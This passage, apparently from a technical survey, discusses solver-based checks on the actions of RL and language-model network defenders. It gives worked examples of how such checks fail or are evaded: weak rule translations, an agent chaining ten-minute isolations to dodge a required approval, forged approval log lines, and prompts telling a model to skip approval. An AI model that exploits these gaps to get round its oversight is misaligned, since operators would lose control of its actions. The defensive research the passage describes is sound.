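One of two standard techniques for reducing the time is caching, where the defender stores answers and reuses them. In the earlier example with four detectors, the smallest draws for one, two, three and four active detectors are 2, 5, 9 and 15 units. Once the solver has found these numbers, the defender can check a request for three detectors by comparing 9 with any power cap. It has to discard the stored numbers whenever a detector's estimated draw changes or an engineer adds a rule. Caching is less useful if 100 devices with four detectors each share one supply and the answer depends on which detectors are already on, because there are then $2^{400}$ possible patterns.

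The other technique is incremental solving. The program loads the permanent constraints into the solver once, adds the proposed action, gets an answer, and removes only the action before the next query. The solver can keep any conflicts it has found among the permanent constraints instead of finding them again. This suits CSRL's repeated proposals within one step, where only the action changes between queries.

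### Fallback actions when the solver does not answer

Neither technique guarantees an answer in time, so the defender also needs a time limit and a fallback action. In Kim and colleagues' shield, an optimiser looks for the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal. If it runs out of time, the shield takes any permitted action from a plain solver. In their results, accepting any permitted action lowered the success rate by at most 2 percentage points for the two fully trained robots, but from 69% to 47% for the robot without sensors. Their published procedure sets no time limit for the plain solver, so a slow answer there would still delay the robot.

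Pranger and Könighofer let the designer choose the fallback. It can be one fixed safe action, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the learner values most. If no action meets the risk limit, a shield that masks actions in advance permits only the least risky ones. Choosing by risk needs no solver because the risks are already stored.

CSRL has no stored risks, so it would be safest to check the fallback first. At the start of each step, the utility's defender could use the solver to check whether the present set of detectors still meets the limits. If it does, the defender has a verified option and can use the remaining time to check the policy's proposals. If even the first check doesn't finish in time, the defender could switch to a detector plan that an engineer has approved for low power, and call the engineer.

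Dutta's CyberARM planner slowed down most when its constraints were tight. If the detector check behaves the same way, it will be slowest, and most likely to time out, when power is scarce, which is also when a wrong action does the most harm. The time limit should therefore be based on tests with tight constraints rather than on typical queries.

When the solver returns unknown, the defender should block the action without penalising the policy. The action may be safe, and a penalty would teach the policy to avoid actions that are hard to check. The program can leave the unresolved proposal out of the training data and log the query so that an engineer can simplify the formula or allow more time. It can also leave out the fallback action, which the policy did not choose, so that PPO does not learn from an action paired with the wrong probability.

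## SMT checks on defenders built from language models

CSRL's policy chooses from 14 actions, while a defender built from a large language model writes its own tool calls. Each call names a function, such as one that isolates a host, and fills in its arguments, such as the host's name and a number of minutes. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested such a defender on two live networks that joined office and industrial systems. It warns that a language model's unconstrained actions can introduce significant operational risk.

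### Open-ended calls and rules in prose

On a network of 200 hosts, a tool that isolates one host for a whole number of minutes, up to a day, allows 288,000 different calls. Building an action mask would mean testing all of them at every step, while checking only the call the model proposes takes a single query.

The arguments also need checking, because an intruder may be able to influence them. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system that limits the model to a closed list of intents and compares each argument with a strict pattern. The pattern can confirm that a network address is valid, but not whether it belongs to the water utility's only working server. A solver could check this if the formula included the state of the network.

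The requirements are often in a document written for people. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that in realistic tests, some tools run any well-formed call, and only the model's reading of the policy document prevents a violation. That is a weak safeguard. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two language models draft response plans for real security incidents. Adding the same policy text to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break the rules much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often.

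### Turning an airline's policy into constraints

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) puts the Z3 solver between a language model and its tools. With a language model's help, a person first translates the written policy into SMT-LIB, a standard text format for SMT solvers. For each restricted tool, an expert also lists the facts the check needs and the condition that must hold, such as "this cancellation is allowed".

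When the model proposes a call, another language model extracts those facts from the conversation and the call's arguments. Z3 then checks them against the policy. If Z3 returns sat, the call runs. If it returns unsat, the framework blocks the call and returns the unsat core as an explanation. The first model can revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the user, whereas CSRL has no such limit.

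Winston and colleagues tested the framework on business tools, not network defence. They used the airline customer-service part of τ²-bench, which has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and GPT-4o extracted the facts.

With the check, the share of record-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer of the correct calls. Task success improved only slightly.

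The agent was also more consistent with the check. Winston and colleagues ran every task four times and compared the chance of success in one run with the chance of success in all four. The chance of success in all four was 40% lower than in one run without the check, and 26% lower with it. For example, if the agent succeeded half the time in a single run, it would succeed in all four runs 30% of the time without the check and 37% of the time with it.

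The remaining 29% may be due to gaps in the formulas or to GPT-4o extracting the wrong facts. Some of the calls may also have obeyed the policy without being what the task required. Winston and colleagues do not separate these causes.

Gaps in the formulas probably contributed, because translation into SMT-LIB was difficult. When a language model wrote the SMT-LIB directly, its output had syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules. Sending Z3's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax, but the resulting 50 to 60 lines left out many essential constraints.

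An automated-reasoning tool in Amazon's Bedrock service did better. It produced about 600 lines, which covered roughly 95% of the policy according to a language-model judge. But many rules were still too weak. One rule allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later ones, so Z3 approved those too.

The final version combined this tool with custom prompts and manual corrections. Winston and colleagues found some of the weak rules by running the benchmark, then repaired them. This is sensible engineering, but their results come from the same benchmark, so the check may do worse on new tasks.

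Other systems look for translation errors automatically. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has one language model translate a manual while another writes sample sequences of calls and labels each as compliant or not. A program reports where the translation disagrees with the labels, and the models revise the translation or the labels. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the translation correct. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to search for conflicts between two formal versions of a manual, but this would miss a mistake that both versions share.

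A translation can also be too strict. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a rule that required an agent to authenticate the user before using any tool, including the two tools that perform authentication. A comparison of tool names detected this deadlock without a solver. The utility could make the same mistake by requiring an engineer's approval before every tool call, including the one that requests approval.

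### Checking a thirty-minute isolation

Suppose the utility's policy has three sentences. The defender may isolate a server for up to ten minutes. An engineer must approve any longer isolation. The operators must always be able to reach at least one of the two servers.

The defender finds an intruder on the second server and proposes a call that would isolate that server for 30 minutes. No engineer has approved the call, and the first server will go down for maintenance in 20 minutes. Let $p$ stand for "the call is permitted", $n$ for the number of minutes requested, $a$ for "an engineer has approved", and $m$ for the number of minutes the other server will stay reachable.

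A literal translation of the first sentence is $n \le 10 \rightarrow p$, or "if the isolation lasts at most ten minutes, the call is permitted". When $n$ is 30, this formula is true whether or not $p$ is true. The solver can therefore set $p$ to true and return sat, which is the same error as in the airline's cancellation rule. The correct translation states what permission requires:

$$\big(p \rightarrow (n \le 10 \lor a)\big) \land (p \rightarrow n \le m)$$

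The checker then adds the proposed call and the facts:

$$p \land n = 30 \land \neg a \land m = 20$$

The solver returns unsat, so the checker blocks the call. The call breaks two rules, but a minimal unsat core contains only one conflict. If the checker reports only the missing approval, the defender may wait for an engineer to approve the call and then be blocked again because the requested 30 minutes exceeds the 20-minute limit. A request for ten minutes would pass immediately.

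When those ten minutes end, the defender could request another ten. The first server would still have ten minutes left, so this call would pass too, and the second server would be isolated for 20 minutes without approval. To prevent this, the engineer can add a variable $u$ for the minutes of isolation already used in the incident and replace $n \le 10$ with $u + n \le 10$.

The verdict also depends on where the facts come from. A network defender's conversation would include logs, and an intruder could write a log line claiming that an engineer had approved the isolation. The utility should therefore read $a$ from its approval system and $m$ from its maintenance schedule. If $a$ has no value, the solver can set it to true, so the checker should not run the query until every required fact has a value.

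### Tests on security work

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies formal rules to tool calls that isolate hosts, block addresses and disable accounts. The system checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It uses nuXmv, a model checker, to explore every path through a simplified model of the plan. If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path in words and prompts the language model to repair the plan.

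Checking the whole plan makes it possible to enforce rules about what must happen later, such as closing every incident ticket. *Soteria* (2026) also checks whole plans. It carries forward the guarantees of each tool call, tests whether they satisfy the next tool's precondition, and rejects plans that could get stuck.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security analyst's work and an unsafe plan that broke each one. Their system caught all seven plans, while a simplified checker that examined calls one at a time caught only one. The system also caught four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to prompts designed to produce them, including a prompt that told it to skip approval. These tests are small and use known violations, so they do not measure how many dangerous plans the rules would miss.

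One of the seven rules has a formula that is weaker than the sentence it translates. The sentence requires human approval before a strong action, but the formula requires only that the plan has called the tool that requests approval. The sample safe plan makes the request and then isolates the host without checking the answer. Unless the tool itself stops the plan after a refusal, the plan could isolate the host without approval and still satisfy the formula.

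Barbieri and colleagues used real data from 200 closed incidents at a financial-sector security centre. Their checker removed 466 unapproved isolations and restorations from the models' plans. The checker is an ordinary rule engine, and they mention a solver as a possible extension for richer policies. The plans are lists drawn from five action names, with no durations or other numbers, so a solver would have added little. None of the incidents triggered the rules on mandatory containment or on preserving evidence, so the incidents tested only the approval rules.

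### Horizon3's catalogue of permitted actions

Another approach is to give the language model a short list of actions. *Stable Agentic Control* (2026), a paper from the security company Horizon3, does this for endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for signs of attack. The model chooses changes to EDR policies from a finite catalogue, and fixed programs handle calculations such as the attacker's best response to a given defence.

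The paper's abstract mentions no SMT solver. Its formal guarantee is a stability proof checked by Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof shows that the defender can steer the system, work out its condition from uneven sensor data, and keep the effect of an attacker's disturbances within bounds. It applies to any defender or attacker that keeps to the catalogues. The proof covers the design as a whole, whereas CSRL's solver checks actions one at a time.

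A listed change may still be unsafe at a particular moment, although this matters less for EDR settings than for isolating servers.

With Claude Sonnet 4 making the choices, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a greedy rule-based defender, which always took the step that looked best at the time. The result was the same in all 40 runs, but it does not show how the design would compare with a defender that plans ahead. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose only from the catalogue but settled on weaker defences.

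Horizon3 (2026) has a commercial interest in these results because it sells NodeZero, a security platform that it promotes in the announcement as now able to adjust EDR policies automatically without weakening a customer's overall defence. The company also reports that the model never proposed an action outside the catalogue in more than 420 deployments. Because the architecture enforces the catalogue, this is evidence that the restriction works, but it doesn't show that every permitted change is harmless on a live network.

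### A refusal in text and a penalty in training

When Winston and colleagues' framework blocks a call, it adds the explanation to the text the model reads before its next proposal. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) uses similar feedback for incident response, describing why an action would or would not be effective. This feedback can change the next proposal, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may propose the same forbidden isolation again if the next incident starts a new conversation without the explanation.

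Unlike an explanation, CSRL's penalty usually comes too late to affect the next proposal but has a lasting effect on the policy. It also carries less information, since a penalty of 5 does not show whether the isolation was too long or lacked approval. An explanation can include the limit that the call exceeded.

An explanation may not give the model a useful next step. Anand and colleagues found that agents can keep attempting blocked calls and never finish the task, so their system also recommends a permitted call that makes progress, or uses Z3 to find permitted arguments. If the system has access to the model's next-token probabilities, it can instead mask unsafe calls as the model writes. Like an action mask, this changes the model's output without changing its weights.

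A language model can also learn from penalties. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write formal specifications, describes a common method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a defender writes four calls, of which three pass and earn a reward of 1 each, and one is blocked and earns −1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each passing call has an advantage of 0.58 and the blocked call has an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes the blocked call less likely. If all four calls fail and receive the same penalty, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

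No published work appears to train a language-model defender on an SMT solver's verdicts about the defender's own actions. *SAT-RL* (2026) comes close technically, since it trains models to solve logic problems with Z3 and other solvers. However, it rewards correct answers, working solver code and accurate formulas, so the model learns to use a solver rather than to follow its verdicts. *SENTINEL* (2026) rewards a model for respecting constraints before it changes anything, but its "Solver" is the model being trained, not an SMT solver.

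*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) is closest to CSRL's combination of blocking and learning. It uses temporal-logic checks on a model's tool calls both to enforce a procedure and to train the model to follow it, but it does not use an SMT solver.
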